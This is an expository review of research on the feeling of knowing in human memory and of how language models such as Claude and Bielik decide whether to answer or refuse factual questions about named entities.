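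The rival explanation is that people infer the feeling of knowing from other information, without any access to the missing answer. One possible source is the *cue*, the question or prompt that starts the search for the answer, which is called the *target*. On the *cue-familiarity* account, people have a strong feeling of knowing when the cue is familiar, whether or not the target is in memory.

Both accounts predict that the feeling will be more accurate than chance. Someone who has often come across questions about Australian geography has probably come across their answers too, so how familiar a question feels would also help indicate whether they know the answer. In 1984, Nelson and colleagues listed six possible mechanisms of each kind and concluded that the evidence was not yet enough to decide between them. To test the two accounts separately, researchers had to change how familiar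 a cue was without changing memory for its target, and the reverse.

### Choosing whether to remember or calculate

Reder and Ritter (1992), in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, used arithmetic because they could control how often people met each problem. Participants practised problems with two-digit numbers, such as 23 × 27, some of them many times. Whenever a problem appeared, they had 850 milliseconds to choose between retrieving the answer from memory and calculating it. *To Calculate or Not to Calculate* (Schunn, Reder and colleagues, 1997) explains that this limit was there to stop people from finding the answer before choosing. Participants who chose retrieval then had 1.4 seconds to start answering, and those who chose calculation had 20 seconds. Correct retrievals earned far more, so participants had a reason to choose retrieval, but only for answers they could recall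 quickly.

People generally chose well. They could usually answer in time when they had chosen retrieval, and usually could not when they had chosen calculation. But their choices were predicted better by how often they had seen the parts of a problem than by whether they knew its answer. Reder and Ritter also included practised problems with the operator changed, for example from multiplication to addition. Participants had not learned the answers to these problems, yet they chose retrieval as often as for the original ones.

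The trace-access view can still explain this. A participant might have mistaken the altered problem for the original and started to retrieve the original's answer. The feeling would then come from a partly retrieved answer, although the wrong one.

Schunn and colleagues tested this objection by giving 25 students problems that each appeared 7, 14 or 28 times. For some of the problems, the screen usually went blank as soon as the student had chosen between retrieval and calculation, so the student gave an answer and saw the correct one on only about two of every seven appearances. These problems therefore became familiar, but students had little chance to learn the answers.

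Students knew the answers to only 9.6% of these problems, compared with 25.9% of the ordinary ones. But once Schunn and colleagues accounted for the total time a student had spent with a problem, how often students chose retrieval did not differ between the two kinds. How often a student had made the choice for a problem also predicted further choices of retrieval, but not how quickly the student could answer. This is strong evidence against the early-glimpse explanation, because most of these trials gave the student no answer to learn, right or wrong.

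Schunn and colleagues also built a computer model of the choice. Each problem that a person has seen leaves a record in memory, with a baseline activation that grows with every exposure and fades with time. When a new problem appears, its numbers and operator send further activation to every stored problem that contains them. The chance of choosing retrieval depends on the most active stored problem:

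$$P(\text{retrieve}) = N\left(\frac{A - T}{\sigma}\right).$$

Here $A$ is that problem's activation, $T$ is the person's threshold, $\sigma$ sets how variable the choices are, and $N$ is the share of a standard normal curve below the value in brackets. Schunn and colleagues set $\sigma$ at 45 for everyone and fitted a separate threshold for each person. A person chooses retrieval half the time when activation equals the threshold, and about 84% of the time when it is 45 units higher.

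This equation does not include the strength of the answer. If someone has practised 23 × 27 and now sees the same numbers with a different operator, both numbers still activate the stored multiplication problem, so the person is likely to choose retrieval. The model also explains why anyone would consult familiarity when they could simply try to remember. Activation has to reach the stored problem before it can spread to the answer, so people can judge familiarity early and without extra effort.

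Brain recordings fit this order of events. Paynter, Reder and Kieffaber (2009), in *Knowing we know before we know*, repeated the arithmetic task while measuring electrical activity at the scalp. In the 19 people whose data they could analyse, activity between 180 and 280 milliseconds after the problem appeared already differed between trials where people successfully retrieved the answer and trials where they calculated it. Paynter and colleagues interpret this as a rapid judgement of how easily the person perceives the problem. Some unconscious retrieval may already have begun by then, so the behavioural results of Schunn and colleagues are better evidence on that point.

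### Changing the cue and the target separately

In Reder's experiments, people judge whether they know an answer before they try to recall it, whereas in Hart's method they judge after recall has failed. Psychologists call both judgements a "feeling of knowing", but a finding about one may not hold for the other.

Schwartz and Metcalfe (1992), in *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, tested the judgements people make after they fail to recall something. Participants learned pairs of words, each made up of a cue and a target. They had rated half of the cues for pleasantness in a separate task, which made those cues more familiar but gave no information about the targets. They also produced some of the targets themselves, which generally makes a word easier to remember, and only read the others.

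The two changes had opposite effects:

| Change | Recall of the target | Feeling of knowing |
|---|---|---|
| Rating the cue beforehand | No change | Stronger |
| Producing the target | Better | No change |

If people's feeling of knowing the answer depended on the strength of the target, it should have been stronger when they had made the targets themselves, and the pleasantness ratings should have had no effect.

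The effect of rating the cues is the more convincing part of this result. People judge only the targets they fail to recall, and producing a target helps them recall it. The best-learned targets are therefore never judged, and the produced targets that remain may be little stronger than the ones participants read. This selection could hide a real effect of target strength on the feeling, but it cannot explain why familiar cues strengthened the feeling, because rating the cues had no effect on recall.

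Schwartz and Metcalfe's third experiment, which used general-knowledge questions, gave a less clear result, because earlier exposure to either the question (the cue) or the answer strengthened the feeling of knowing. A fourth experiment, designed to correct problems in the third, again found an effect only for the cue.

Metcalfe, Schwartz and Joaquim followed this in 1993 with four experiments that varied how often people saw a cue separately from how well they could remember its target. Participants learned one pair of words and then another, in arrangements like these (the words are only illustrations):

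| First pair | Second pair | Times the tested cue appeared | Likely effect on memory for the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| garden–boat | garden–boat | 2 | Repetition helps |
| garden–boat | garden–ship | 2 | A similar target may help |
| garden–boat | garden–candle | 2 | An unrelated target competes |
| garden–boat | window–candle | 1 | No repetition and no competition |

If the feeling came from the target, it should be much stronger in the first row than in the third. If it came from the cue, it should be about equal in the first three rows and weaker in the fourth. The feeling was stronger the more times the cue had appeared, and none of the four experiments found that it depended on memory for the target. The same was true of the feeling that a word is on the tip of the tongue.

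One of the four experiments could not exclude a third possibility, that people respond to how much comes to mind in total, whether it is right or wrong. Koriat (1993) proposed such an account, and *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics* (Koriat and Levy-Sadot, 2001) combined it with cue familiarity in a two-stage model. *An analysis of the determinants of the feeling of knowing* (Thomas, Bulevich and Dubois, 2012) described a general consensus that people infer the feeling of knowing from several sources, including familiarity with parts of the question and knowledge of its topic.

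### From a stronger feeling to fewer "don't know" answers

A misleading feeling does harm mainly when people rely on it to decide whether to answer. Hanczakowski, Pasek and colleagues tested whether people do this in *Cue familiarity and 'don't know' responding in episodic memory tasks*. Participants rated half of the cues for pleasantness, then learned pairs of Polish nouns. In the recognition test, they could choose one of three targets or say they didn't know. The instructions in the first experiment discouraged guessing.

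| Experiment | "Don't know" with unrated cues | "Don't know" with rated cues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 24% |
| 2 | 37% | 33% |
| 3 | 35% | 29% |

Hanczakowski and colleagues say familiar cues produce an "illusion of knowledge". In these experiments, the illusion did surprisingly little harm to accuracy. In the first, participants answered 6 percentage points more of the questions about rated cues, and the share they answered correctly rose by 4 points. Roughly two-thirds of the additional answers were therefore right, compared with the one-third expected from guessing among three options. Among the answers participants chose to give, the proportion correct stayed at 82%.

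The likely reason is that participants had been too cautious. They could have recognised many of the targets for which they said "don't know", so making them more willing to answer removed some needless refusals along with some warranted ones. This would do more harm to people who had learned almost none of the pairs, because most of their additional answers would be guesses. The harm from a false sense of familiarity therefore depends on how much people know and how readily they already answer.

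### Why the shortcut usually works

Outside the laboratory, people who come across a question many times usually come across its answer too. Someone who follows tennis hears players' names together with their nationalities, rivals and results. If they can't recall who won a certain final, their familiarity with the players is a good reason to expect they would recognise the winner's name. Someone who doesn't follow tennis will find the question unfamiliar, and will usually be right to think they are less likely to recognise the name.

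The arithmetic experiments reproduce this link on a small scale. In Paynter and colleagues' version, the correct answer stayed on the screen for at least two seconds after every problem. As a problem came up more often, people chose retrieval more often and retrieved the answer more accurately. Familiarity was a good guide because people had a chance to learn the answer each time they saw the problem.

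Under these conditions the shortcut can be very accurate. In Schunn and colleagues' experiment, gamma averaged 0.82 for multiplication and 0.87 for an invented operation, even though participants were not shown the answers to some problems on most trials. Nelson and colleagues' much lower figure, about 0.28, comes from a harder task. The arithmetic problems ranged from new to heavily practised, which are easy to tell apart, whereas Hart's method removes every question whose answer people can recall, so they must distinguish among questions they have already failed. The feeling can therefore help people decide whether to start a search, even if it is a poor guide to what a failed search has missed.

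Familiarity with a whole subject is a less precise guide. Nelson and colleagues suggested that a sports expert might have an unrealistically strong feeling of knowing which player had the most hits in the 1937 World Series, though very few people know this, including experts. Nobody had yet tested how expertise affects the feeling of knowing for such questions. The expert would still have a better chance than most people of picking the right player from a list, so some extra confidence would be reasonable.

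### Knowing quickly that one does not know

People can also decide very quickly that they lack an answer. Nelson and colleagues cite work by Kolers and Palef (1976) and Glucksberg and McCloskey (1981), which found that people give up a search fastest when they find nothing relevant in memory. Stopping then is sensible because a person usually learns a fact together with something else about its subject. If the subject brings nothing to mind, the fact is probably missing too.

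People can also take a long time to say "don't know". In Nelson and colleagues' first experiment, where people were told to search hard, a correct answer typically took about 10 seconds, while people who gave no answer typically searched for about 20. They had presumably recalled enough relevant information to keep trying. When people gave no answer, they searched longer if their feeling of knowing was strong. Across all failed questions, however, search time had no reliable relation to whether they later recognised the answer. A weak feeling of knowing can therefore lead people to stop searching for an answer they do know.

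People sometimes refuse quickly to answer questions about very familiar subjects. Nelson and colleagues give the example of President Reagan's telephone number. Almost everyone in 1984 had heard of Reagan, but few would have tried to memorize his number. They also compare asking for the name of the man who assassinated Abraham Lincoln with asking for his shoe size. Somebody might remember the theatre, the date and the leg he broke when he jumped to the stage. These memories make it seem likely that the name is in memory too, but they don't make it seem any more likely that the shoe size is.

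These examples are thought experiments, but they rule out the simplest form of the cue-familiarity account, in which a famous name makes any question about that person feel answerable. People also seem to register whether they have come across the *combination* of person and fact. Schunn and colleagues' model allows for this, because a stored problem becomes most active when several of its parts appear together. Most people have stored something that connects the assassin with a name, but not with a shoe size.

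People can still mistake a new question for one they know. In Reder and Ritter's experiment, changing the operator in a practised arithmetic problem made a new problem, but people chose to retrieve the answer from memory as often as before. They had less than a second to decide, and the new problem had the same two numbers as the practised one. A new combination is probably easiest to miss when people are in a hurry and it closely resembles an old one.

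### When familiarity comes without the answer

Thomas and colleagues attribute errors in the feeling of knowing to cues that don't predict whether the person will later remember the answer. Familiarity misleads people in this way when the word or problem they are shown becomes more familiar but its answer becomes no easier to retrieve. This happens when people rate the word for pleasantness or see the problem repeatedly without its answer.

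Familiarity can also make questions feel answerable outside the laboratory. Someone who walks past a film poster every morning for a month will come to know the title well. If the poster doesn't name the film's editor, they won't learn from it who the editor was, but a question about who edited the film may still feel more answerable than it did a month earlier.

The added familiarity leads to a wrong decision only if the person doesn't already know the answer and the increase is large enough to push them past their threshold for answering or continuing to search. A cautious person might see the poster every day and still say "I don't know", while someone with a lower threshold would name an editor after a week.

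## How do partial and wrong memories add to the feeling of knowing?

Someone trying to remember who edited a film may think of the editor's initials, another film the editor worked on or the name of a different editor. Each of these can strengthen the feeling that they know the answer. According to the *accessibility account*, this feeling of knowing grows with how much comes to mind during a search and how easily it comes, whether or not it is right. The feeling is usually accurate because most of what people remember is right. It becomes unreliable when a question brings mostly wrong information to mind.

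### Counting right and wrong letters

Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, objected to how earlier researchers had tested the role of partial memories. In a 1973 experiment by Blake, people memorised three letters, such as LBN, and later had to report three letters, guessing if necessary. The more letters they got right, the more often they felt they would recognise the whole string, from 32% of the time with no correct letters to 73% with two. But Blake marked the letters as right or wrong, and the participants could not see those marks, so the result does not explain how they knew when to be confident.

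Koriat let people report only the letters they thought they remembered. Thirty students saw 40 strings of four consonants, such as FKDR, for one second each. After about 18 seconds of naming ink colours as a distraction, they reported as many letters as they could. They earned a point for each correct letter but lost all their points for that string if any letter was wrong, which discouraged guessing. They then estimated their chance of picking the string out of eight options, and took that test.

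| Letters reported | Average estimate | Strings recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 12% |
| 1 | 21% | 53% |
| 2 | 40% | 51% |
| 3 | 64% | 70% |
| 4 | 88% | 90% |

To separate the effects of right and wrong letters, Koriat compared reports with the same number of correct letters but different numbers of wrong ones. When students reported more wrong letters, they had a stronger feeling of knowing in 19 of 20 comparisons, but they were less likely to recognise the string in 15 of 19.

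Twice, a student reported four letters that were all wrong, and the estimates for these averaged 90%. Both times the student had correctly recalled the previous string instead, with every letter in the right order.

Such cases were rare, because 89% of the letters that students reported were right. The total number of letters a student reported was therefore a good indication of how many were correct. Students' estimates predicted recognition with a gamma of 0.55, and Koriat and Levy-Sadot give a gamma of 0.58 for the simple count of letters. Since the feeling was no more accurate than this count, the results don't require a separate monitor that could detect the string in memory.

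Students did have some sense of which letters were right. When they reported four letters, their estimates averaged 89% if all four were correct and 82% if some were wrong. A second experiment, with 24 students and five-letter strings, suggests that students judged partly by speed. They started more quickly when their letters were correct. For the same number of letters, their estimates averaged 43% after a fast start and 39% after a slow one. People can use speed as a clue to accuracy without any access to the missing answer.

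These results are correlations, since Koriat did not control which letters came to mind. Students who had just reported several letters may also have felt obliged to give a high estimate. Koriat raised this second objection, and his next study avoided it.

### Questions that bring wrong answers to mind

If the feeling of knowing is accurate only because memory is mostly right, it should fail on questions for which memory is mostly wrong. Koriat (1995), in *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing*, gave 36 students 95 general-knowledge questions, including many chosen because they often elicit wrong answers. He used Hart's method with a four-option test, but had students estimate their chances on every question, even those they had answered.

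Two numbers describe each question:

$$\text{accessibility} = \frac{\text{people who gave any answer}}{\text{people asked}}, \qquad \text{output accuracy} = \frac{\text{people who gave the right answer}}{\text{people who gave any answer}}.$$

Fourteen students named someone as the first Roman emperor, but none said Augustus, so that question has an accessibility of 39% and an output accuracy of zero. Only six students gave an original surname for Bob Dylan, but all six said Zimmerman, so the accessibility is 17% and the output accuracy is 100%. On Koriat's account, accessibility should determine how strong the feeling of knowing is, and output accuracy should determine whether people can trust it.

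Koriat compared 52 questions that got mostly right answers with 37 that got mostly wrong ones. A single wrong answer dominated for only three of the 37, including the question about the capital of Holland. When asked which state Yale University is in, people named nine different wrong states.

The feeling predicted recognition with a gamma of 0.69 when most answers were right, but no better than chance (gamma = −0.05) when most were wrong. On these misleading questions, students with a strong feeling of knowing gave themselves, on average, a 94% chance of picking the right answer, but did so only 31% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

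Someone who has just written down a wrong answer will expect to find it among the options, so part of this result is ordinary overconfidence. Koriat therefore repeated the analysis using only the questions that each student had left blank. Gamma was 0.50 for the questions that usually drew right answers and again −0.05 for the misleading ones, so the misleading questions also misled students who could not think of an answer.

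In a second experiment, 30 students had only five seconds to make an estimate, and the later test had two options. Koriat matched the misleading questions with others that drew about as many answers, but mostly right ones, and added questions that drew hardly any answers. The estimates in the table leave out the few questions that students answered within the five seconds.

| Answers the question usually draws | Average estimate | Recognised | Gamma |
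|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly right | 76% | 73% | 0.31 |
| Mostly wrong | 76% | 44% | −0.18 |
| Hardly any | 59% | 45% | 0.02 |

The feeling was equally strong for the first two groups, although students were much better at recognising the answers in one of them. The negative gamma means that on misleading questions, students were less likely to be correct when the feeling was stronger.

In a third experiment, when any of the 18 students could not answer a question, they wrote down whatever clues they had, such as a letter, the number of syllables or a similar-sounding word. They listed an average of 0.38 clues for questions that people usually answer, rightly or wrongly, and 0.17 for questions that people rarely answer. The difference supports the account, but both numbers are small. Either people act on clues that they can't put into words, as Koriat suggests, or the feeling also has other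 sources.

Koriat included so many misleading questions on purpose, and gamma across all 95 questions was still 0.49. His results therefore suggest that the feeling's accuracy depends on the questions, not that the feeling is usually wrong. It is also less certain that people can't judge the quality of their clues. Students in the first experiment gave higher estimates after right answers (95%) than after wrong ones (84%). *The Relationship between Feelings-of-Knowing and Partial Knowledge for General Knowledge Questions* (Norman, Blakstad and colleagues, 2016) describes earlier findings on this point as inconsistent.

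### Familiarity first, then content

The experiments on cue familiarity suggested that the feeling of knowing comes from how familiar the question is, while Koriat's suggest that it comes from what the question brings to mind. Koriat and Levy-Sadot proposed that both contribute, at different times. Of the Israeli students asked which state Yale is in, 42% named a state, but none named the right one. Those who gave no answer put their chance of recognising the right state at 45%, but only 8% recognised it. In another group, asked about the College of William and Mary, nobody named a state, and the students correctly felt that they didn't know. Both questions have the same possible answers, so Koriat and Levy-Sadot concluded that people search through them only if the college is familiar.

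Their model has these steps:

1. The person reads the question, and the familiarity of its subject produces a quick first feeling.
2. If that feeling is very weak, the person says "don't know" without searching.
3. If it is strong enough, the person searches memory, and possible answers and fragments come to mind.
4. The more that comes to mind, and the more easily, the stronger the feeling becomes, whether or not the material is right.
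5. With more time, the person may examine the material and reason about whether it fits the question.

To test the model, Koriat and Levy-Sadot wrote 18 sets of four questions. One set asked who choreographed *Swan Lake* and who composed its music, and asked the same about a much less familiar ballet, *The Legend of Joseph*. Most people can think of many composers but few choreographers. In a preliminary study, people rated the familiar subjects at 9.0 out of 10 and the unfamiliar ones at 2.8. In 40 seconds, they listed about seven members of the large categories, such as composers, and two of the small ones, such as choreographers.

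Forty other students each saw half of the questions and estimated their chance of picking the right answer from four options. The averages below are calculated from the means and test statistics in the paper.

| | Few possible answers (choreographers) | Many possible answers (composers) |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar subject (*Swan Lake*) | 43% | 55% |
| Unfamiliar subject (*The Legend of Joseph*) | 32% | 34% |

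When the subject was familiar, students were about 12 points more confident if there were many possible answers. When it was unfamiliar, the difference was only about 2 points. Having more composers to choose from should, if anything, have made them less sure of finding the right one. The questions were so hard that students picked the right answer 28% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so most of the added confidence was unfounded.

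Students recalled a few more right answers when the subject was familiar and the category large, so a monitor that detected the answer in memory could have produced the same pattern. This explanation is unlikely, though, because the pattern also appeared in the eight sets for which nobody recalled a right answer.

The model's prediction about timing was less well supported. It predicts that the number of possible answers matters only once a search has begun, and so should not affect a snap judgement. Sixty students decided whether each question should count towards their score in a later test, half of them immediately, in about two seconds, and half after ten seconds. Having more possible answers raised the share of "yes" decisions from 40% to 57% in the delayed group, but also from 35% to 48% in the immediate group. The effect was smaller, from 48% to 55%, in a follow-up where students took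 1.7 seconds.

Koriat and Levy-Sadot replied that a word such as "composer" may call up associations automatically while people are still reading. This explanation is plausible, but they added it after seeing the results. They also cited a 1997 study by Schwartz and Smith in which the amount of information mattered only when the cue was *unfamiliar*, the opposite of what the model predicts. There is good evidence that familiarity and content both strengthen the feeling of knowing, but weaker evidence that familiarity has to come first.

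### When the answer is on the tip of the tongue

A strong feeling of knowing can be right even when recall fails. In a *tip-of-the-tongue state*, a person can't produce a word but feels sure that they know it and are about to recall it. Brown and McNeill (1966) induced such states by giving people definitions of words. Koriat's *Metamemory* describes how people in this state could often give the word's first letter or number of syllables. Koriat and Lieblich later found that these details were more likely to be right in this state than when people said they did not know the word.

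The person feels as if they can sense the word in memory, which is what we would expect if a monitor had direct access to it. On the accessibility account, the first letter and the syllables produce the feeling. It follows what comes to mind, as it did when it was wrong about Yale, and is right this time because the fragments happen to belong to the right word.

Partial memories can also belong to a different word from the one being sought. Koriat and Lieblich found that definitions produced an inflated feeling of knowing when several other words roughly fitted them. In Koriat's experiment on clues, students who picked the right answer in the final test also said whether it was the one they had been trying to recall. Of the clues Koriat could mark, 71% were correct when students said it was, compared with 24% when they said it was not. Some students in the second group may have had accurate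 clues to a different answer.

### Names that only seem famous

People can also be wrong about why something feels familiar. Lit Hub's *All Publicity is Good Publicity* describes a 1989 experiment by Jacoby, Kelley, Brown and Jasechko in which students read a list of names that were not famous, such as Sebastian Weisdorf. They then judged which names were famous on a longer list that mixed some of these with famous ones, such as the runner Roger Bannister. Students tested right away knew that Weisdorf was not famous, but after a day's delay, students were more likely to mistake such names for famous ones. Psychologists call this the *false-fame effect*.

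The usual explanation is that a name stays familiar after people have forgotten where they saw it. Someone who remembers the list can discount the familiarity, but someone who has forgotten it may reasonably attribute the familiarity to fame. In related experiments, Jacoby, Woloshyn and Kelley (*Becoming Famous Without Being Recognized*, 1989) had people read names while their attention was divided. This made them much worse at recognising the names later, but names they didn't recognise could still seem famous.

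The effect can occur without a day's delay. In *False fame effects emerge following an internal context shift*, Buchli (2019) used a daydreaming task to change people's frame of mind between the two lists. This change was enough to produce the effect, and restoring the original context removed it.

These students judged fame, not whether they could answer a question about Weisdorf. But a name that seems famous probably also makes people expect to know something about the person, even when, as with Weisdorf, they know nothing. Hanczakowski, Zawadzka and colleagues (2016), in *Metamemory in a Familiar Place*, found that a familiar setting also strengthened people's feeling of knowing and affected how long they spent on unsuccessful memory searches.

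Familiarity can mislead people even when they know where it comes from. Bernstein (2005), in *Making Sense of Memory*, showed 32 students a trivia question and a possible answer, and flashed a word on the screen for a fifth of a second beforehand. Students were more likely to call the answer true if it matched the word. For wrong answers, the rate rose from about 27% to 33%, although students were aware of the repetition. The flashed word had made the answer itself familiar, so checking whether an answer "sounds right" is open to the same kind of error as checking whether a name does.

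### A guide to how long to search

A feeling with so many faults may still be worth having. People can't search their memory for ever, and they need some way to decide when to stop. Suppose that one more second of searching has a probability $p$ of producing an answer worth $V$, and that a second of effort costs $c$. In this simplified version of the problem, it is worth continuing as long as

$$pV > c.$$

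If a quiz contestant earns 10 points for an answer and loses half a point for each second spent searching memory, they should keep searching while the chance of finding the answer in the next second is above 5%. The contestant doesn't know this chance, but the feeling of knowing gives a rough estimate of it.

*Optimal Metacognitive Control of Memory Recall* (Callaway, Griffiths and colleagues, 2023) develops this idea into a full model. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) summarises the model as a process in which evidence builds up gradually, with a rule for the best time to stop. In the model, people keep searching when the feeling is strong and stop when it is weak, because it indicates how likely they are to succeed. In two experiments, Callaway and colleagues found that people reported stronger memories for the items they were likely to recall and directed their searches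 accordingly, as the model predicts.

This is a good defence of the feeling as a guide to searching, where mistakes usually do little harm. A student who is wrongly confident about Yale wastes a few seconds. Mistakes matter more when a person is deciding whether to give an answer. In *Metamemory*, Koriat describes a 1996 experiment he ran with Goldsmith, in which students won one Israeli shekel for each right answer and lost one for each wrong answer. Students who could skip questions did better than those who had to answer them all. They decided whether to answer almost entirely by how confident they were in the answer that came to mind. Gamma between confidence and the decision to answer was 0.97 for recall questions and 0.93 for multiple-choice questions.

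On questions where confidence was a poor guide, students followed it just as closely and would have lost a lot of money if the researchers had collected their debts. The students acted sensibly given how sure they felt, but they could not tell that their confidence was uninformative on these questions.

### Six ways the feeling misleads

The human experiments point to six distinct errors, each of which could have a counterpart in a language model:

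- A familiar subject makes a question feel answerable even though the person never learned the fact.
- Familiar parts disguise a new combination, as when practised numbers appear with a different operator.
- Wrong answers and fragments strengthen the feeling much as right ones do.
- An accurate memory of something else, such as the previous string of letters, passes for a memory of the answer.
- People mistake the familiarity left by a recent encounter for fame or truth.
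- A question that brings little to mind at first leads people to give up on an answer they do know.

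## Does recognising a name mean that the model can answer the question?

People can mistake familiarity with a subject for the ability to answer a question about it. Claude 3.5 Haiku made a similar error when asked to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", one of the most famous papers in his field, but Karpathy did not write it.

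The Anthropic researchers who had traced Claude's refusal to name Michael Batkin's sport looked for the cause of this error too. Several of the "known entity" and "known answer" features that had been active for Michael Jordan were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly. These features suppressed the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features, which support the default refusal. When the researchers inhibited the "known" features strongly enough, the suppressed features became more active and Claude refused.

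So Claude probably recognised Karpathy's name, and this was enough to prevent a refusal. This is a single example, and the researchers had to inhibit the features strongly, so it can't show how often recognition causes such errors. It also doesn't show whether Claude could have named one of Karpathy's real papers on another attempt. If it could, the refusal was better than a false citation but still unnecessary.

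### What a gate can do with only a name

A gate whose only input is the name has to treat every question about Karpathy alike, whether the user asks where he studied or what he published. Let $p_e$ be the share of questions about entity $e$ that the model would answer correctly. If the gate allows every answer, a share $1-p_e$ of the replies are false answers. If it refuses every question, a share $p_e$ of the replies are needless refusals. The lowest error rate it can reach for that entity is the smaller of these two numbers. Refusing at random doesn't help, because the expected error rate falls between them.

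The lowest possible error for the whole gate is the average over entities, weighted by how often users ask about each:

$$\text{lowest error} = \mathbb{E}_e\left[\min(p_e,\ 1-p_e)\right].$$

Suppose users ask equally often about three people, and the model could answer 90%, 50% and 10% of the questions about them.

| Share answerable | Best policy for this person | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Answer everything | 10% |
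| 50% | Either | 50% |
| 10% | Refuse everything | 10% |

An ideal gate, given the exact share for each person, has an average error of about 23%. A gate that depends only on whether the model recognises a name could do much worse. If the model recognises all three people, the gate lets it answer every question, and half of the answers are wrong.

With ten questions about each person, the ideal signal would still score well on the usual measure, with an AUROC of about 0.86 for picking out answerable questions, but no cut-off would bring its error below 23%. Most of that error comes from half-known people, a kind of case that Ferrando and colleagues left out of their data.

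The two kinds of error may also have different costs. If a false answer is $c$ times as bad as a needless refusal, the gate should answer questions about an entity only when

$$p_e > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

With $c = 3$, the threshold is 75%, so the gate would refuse every question about the half-known person, including the half that the model would have answered correctly. Making the gate more cautious reduces false answers, but doesn't help it separate the questions the model would get right from those it would get wrong.

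### Where the signal is read

A familiarity signal can avoid this limit if it also responds to the attribute the question asks about. The models in these studies process text from left to right, so the activations at a token can reflect only that token and the ones before it. In "Who was LeBron James's first dentist?", the word "dentist" comes after "James", so a signal can reflect it if read at the end of the question but not if read at "James".

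Word order also affects what a signal read at the name can respond to. "Who was the first dentist of LeBron James?" mentions the dentist before the name, so a signal read at "James" could respond to the dentist as well as the name. A researcher who tested only one word order might misjudge what the signal measures.

When the signal is read at the end of the question, the attribute can affect it, but may not. If the reading is equally high for James's birth date and for his dentist, the gate in practice still depends only on the name.

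The activations at a name also contain information about specific attributes, not only familiarity. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) trained a separate linear probe for each attribute, such as a person's birthplace or occupation, on the activations at the last token of the name. The probes could predict the first token of the answer for entities outside their training set. A refusal gate could therefore combine these activations with the attribute in the question, and so treat two questions about the same person differently. A single familiarity score discards the information needed to do this.

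### Familiar athletes, invented medals

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) shows how much better a language model can be at recognising names than at answering questions about them accurately. Brzezinka tested four versions of Bielik, a family of Polish language models, with between 1.5 billion and 11 billion *parameters*, the internal numbers adjusted during training. The questions covered athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones in each group. For people, the prompt was the Polish for "Who is X? Answer in one sentence."

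Brzezinka measured how concentrated the activity in a layer was at the end of the prompt, before the model began to answer. If $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, its share of the total activity is

$$p_i = \frac{a_i^2}{\sum_j a_j^2},$$

and one measure of concentration is the sum of the squared shares, $\sum_i p_i^2$. For four equally active neurons, this sum is 0.25. If one neuron has 70% of the activity and the others have 10% each, it is 0.52. The idea was that a familiar name would produce more concentrated activity. A second measure, the entropy of the shares, captures much the same property.

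The better of the two measures separated famous names from invented ones at every model size, with an AUROC between 0.95 and 1.00 depending on the kind of entity. To see whether the models could also describe the famous athletes correctly, Brzezinka sampled five answers about each and had another language model judge them. An athlete counted as fully correct only if all five answers passed. The strict judge passed answers that were factually correct, while the lenient one required the right person and sport and ignored harmless omissions.

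| Parameters | AUROC, famous against invented athletes | Fully correct, strict | Fully correct, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.95 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5 billion | 0.98 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7 billion | 0.96 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11 billion | 0.97 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

The smallest model separated the names almost perfectly, but it described none of the athletes correctly by the strict standard and only six by the lenient one. Accuracy rose steeply with model size, while the familiarity signal had almost no room to improve. When small models failed, they usually identified the athlete but added something false, such as a world championship title for the footballer Robert Lewandowski.

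Two checks supported the familiarity result. Choosing the best layer after seeing the results makes any signal look better than it is, so Brzezinka also chose the layer using half of the names and tested it on the other half. The average AUROC for athletes was still between 0.93 and 0.97. The signal also separated famous athletes from real but obscure ones, with an AUROC of at least 0.97, so it wasn't just detecting that the invented names were odd.

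The same measures were much less useful *among* the famous athletes, where a gate would need to separate those the model could describe from those it would get wrong. They did no better than a simple measure of the model's uncertainty about its first word. A trained probe reached 0.93 in the largest model, but the group with errors had only nine athletes, and the results for other model sizes were inconsistent.

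The models almost never refused. Their 2,520 answers about athletes, two thirds of which concerned obscure or invented people, included one hedged reply and two refusals, both from the largest model. The instruction to answer in one sentence may have discouraged refusals, but it didn't rule them out. With the same prompts, Google's Gemma 4 12B refused all five times for 24 of the 42 invented athletes, 28 of the obscure ones and 7 of the famous ones. Bielik's training had evidently not linked its familiarity signal to refusing.

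This is a small study by one author, and the accuracy results cover only athletes. The strict scores are probably too low, because the judge could penalise answers cut off at 64 tokens, and verdicts the software couldn't read counted as errors. The lenient scores are a fairer guide, but they come from the same family of judges. Famous names are easy to tell from invented ones, so a near-perfect score doesn't mean that the small and large models are equally familiar with the names.

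The form of the question also affects whether the model answers correctly. "Who is Robert Lewandowski?" doesn't specify which facts to give, so "a Polish footballer" would have been a correct answer. Many of the errors therefore concern details the model didn't need to include. A gate that blocked the whole answer would have prevented the invented title but also withheld the correct identification.

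### Facts that are stored but out of reach

A model may have learned the right fact about the right entity and still be unable to produce it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) separated learning a fact from producing it, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

To test whether a model had *encoded* a fact, it was given the Wikipedia text leading up to the answer. In one task it had to continue the text, and in the other it had to answer a question that replaced the final sentence. The model sampled eight answers to each task, and the fact counted as encoded if most of the gradable answers to either task were right. The test is meant to recreate the conditions in which the model was first trained on the fact.

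Calderon and colleagues tested whether the model *knew* the fact by asking about it without that text. They asked for the club where Oasis first played in two different wordings, and asked twice which band first played there. To count as knowing the fact, the model had to answer each of the four questions correctly most of the time. They also repeated the questions with *thinking*, which lets a model write out its reasoning before it answers.

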